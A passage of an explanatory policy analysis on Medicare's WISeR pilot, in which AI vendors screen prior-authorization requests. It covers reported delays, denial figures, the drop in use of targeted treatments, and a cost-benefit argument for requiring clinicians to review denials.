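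The pilot also exempts reliable doctors. Those who submit at least ten requests in an assessment period and get 90 percent of them approved can skip the process for at least a year. This avoids reviews of low-risk requests, and a vendor can't collect a fee for denying an exempt doctor's request.

### Denials and delays in the first months

CMS and hospitals report very different waits. In a June 2026 letter, the Office of Representative DelBene (2026) and other members of Congress quoted CMS's statement that vendors took from less than a day to about three days to answer. But according to the Office of Senator Maria Cantwell's *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement to Deny Care*, answers at the University of Washington's medical system took 15 to 20 days on average, up from one to three days before the pilot. In a survey of 16 hospitals in the state, procedures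 that used to take about two weeks took four to eight weeks. When Cantwell raised the delays at a Senate hearing, the Miami Herald reported, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. called them "unacceptable" and promised to work on them.

Part of the gap may exist because the two sides measure the wait differently. The members of Congress suspect that CMS stops counting when the vendor decides, although the doctor also needs a tracking number to bill Medicare. According to CMS's guide, creating that number can take 24 to 36 hours. That step can't explain waits of weeks, however. In CMS's internal records, EFF found that many requests missed the 72-hour target and that one went unanswered for 83 days.

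CMS knew about these problems early. It sent warning letters to four of the six vendors between January and March, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (2026). New Jersey's vendor, Genzeon, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. Arizona's vendor, Zyter, hadn't sent any decision letters. Genzeon took full responsibility and replied that it had fixed most of the causes, while Zyter blamed a late start and technical faults. In Washington, Virtix Health told reporters that any pilot of this kind brings challenges, according to OPB's *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program* (2026).

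These letters and replies are mostly about portals, paperwork and backlogs, so they are poor evidence that the clinician requirement caused the delays. The vendors would have needed working portals and decision letters even if software had made every decision.

Data on denials are less complete. By June CMS had released no comprehensive data, and DelBene asked in her letter for each state's approval, dismissal and reversal rates. Records obtained by EFF show that two vendors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix denied more than it approved. In Texas, the vendor approved about 62 percent of requests on first submission and 84 percent after physician review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. Medicare Advantage plans approve more than 92 percent, but a lower rate is unsurprising for WISeR because it covers only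 treatments that CMS picked as prone to misuse.

The Texas figures are an encouraging sign for the clinician requirement. If the physicians reviewed the 38 requests in every 100 that didn't pass at first, they approved 22 of them, or 58 percent. They wouldn't have approved those requests if they had merely signed what the software recommended. However, some of the 22 may have passed because the clinic sent better paperwork, and the figures come from the vendor.

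The pilot has also changed what doctors do. *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (Brown University School of Public Health, 2026) reports a comparison of the six pilot states with the rest of the country. In the first half of 2026, patients in those states received steroid injections for back pain 15 percent less often than expected, and the other targeted treatments nearly 20 percent less often. The difference shrank after the first three months. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) adds that the use of untargeted treatments didn't change significantly, which makes it more likely that the pilot caused the drop. The data include patients outside Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients was probably larger.

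The researchers can't yet tell whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary. Doctors may never have requested some of them because the process was too much trouble. Requiring a clinician to review denials can't protect the patients in those cases, because there is no denial to review.

Congress may still end the pilot. In June, a House committee approved a ban on funding it, but in July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. The stopgap law that keeps the pilot running expires on December 11, 2026.

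### Whether the mandate is worth its cost

The best argument for a mandate is that the insurer's D is too low, because it leaves out what the patient loses. A shop that turns away an honest customer loses a sale, but an insurer that refuses a necessary $1,000 treatment keeps the $1,000 unless the patient appeals or changes insurer. Cantwell's report describes a 78-year-old man with severe back pain who couldn't leave the house or drive while his clinic fought a denial. His injection was approved more than seven weeks after the application.

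Appeals correct wrong denials only if people file them. A 2018 inspector general's report found that Medicare Advantage plans reversed 75 percent of appealed denials, but patients and doctors appealed only about 1 percent of denials. With so few appeals, an insurer could make many wrong denials before appeals cost it much. The appealed denials were probably the strongest cases for reversal, so the report doesn't show that 75 percent of all denials were wrong.

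In the 10,000-request example, the mandate prevents about 325 wrong denials a day at an added cost of $11,240, or about $35 each. The mandate is therefore worthwhile if a wrongly denied patient loses more than $35 that the insurer doesn't count. That is a low threshold for most medical treatments. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes an Oklahoma rancher who made a five-hour round trip for an injection, only to learn that he needed approval first. The trip alone cost him more than $35 at almost any value for his time.

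The mandate also has drawbacks that the $35 leaves out. Patients wait for the reviews, especially if the insurer hires too few doctors. At p = 0.97, the doctor finds about one proper request in 33, so the insurer spends nearly $2,000 on reviews for each wrong denial it prevents. Policyholders or taxpayers eventually pay for this, and for the 25 improper requests a day that the insurer now approves at p = 0.10.

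A regulator could avoid the least useful reviews by charging the insurer for the patient's loss instead. Suppose each wrong denial costs the patient $250. An insurer that had to pay this would approve the requests at p = 0.10, review those at 0.40 and automatically deny the 100 riskiest. Everyone's combined losses would fall by about $73,000 a day compared with free choice. The mandate is much cruder, but it reduces losses by about $70,000 a day if doctors really review the denials. If they only sign them, it doesn't reduce losses at all.

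So the wording of the mandate matters less than whether anyone checks the reviews. A regulator could ask for the time spent on each denial and the share of the software's recommendations that clinicians reject, which would have exposed PxDx quickly. Independent doctors could recheck a random sample of denials. If they checked 1 in 20, a $5,000 penalty for each wrong denial they found would cost the insurer as much on average as a $250 penalty for every wrong denial it made. But doctors often disagree about medical necessity, and an insurer facing $5,000 penalties would have good reason to contest each finding.
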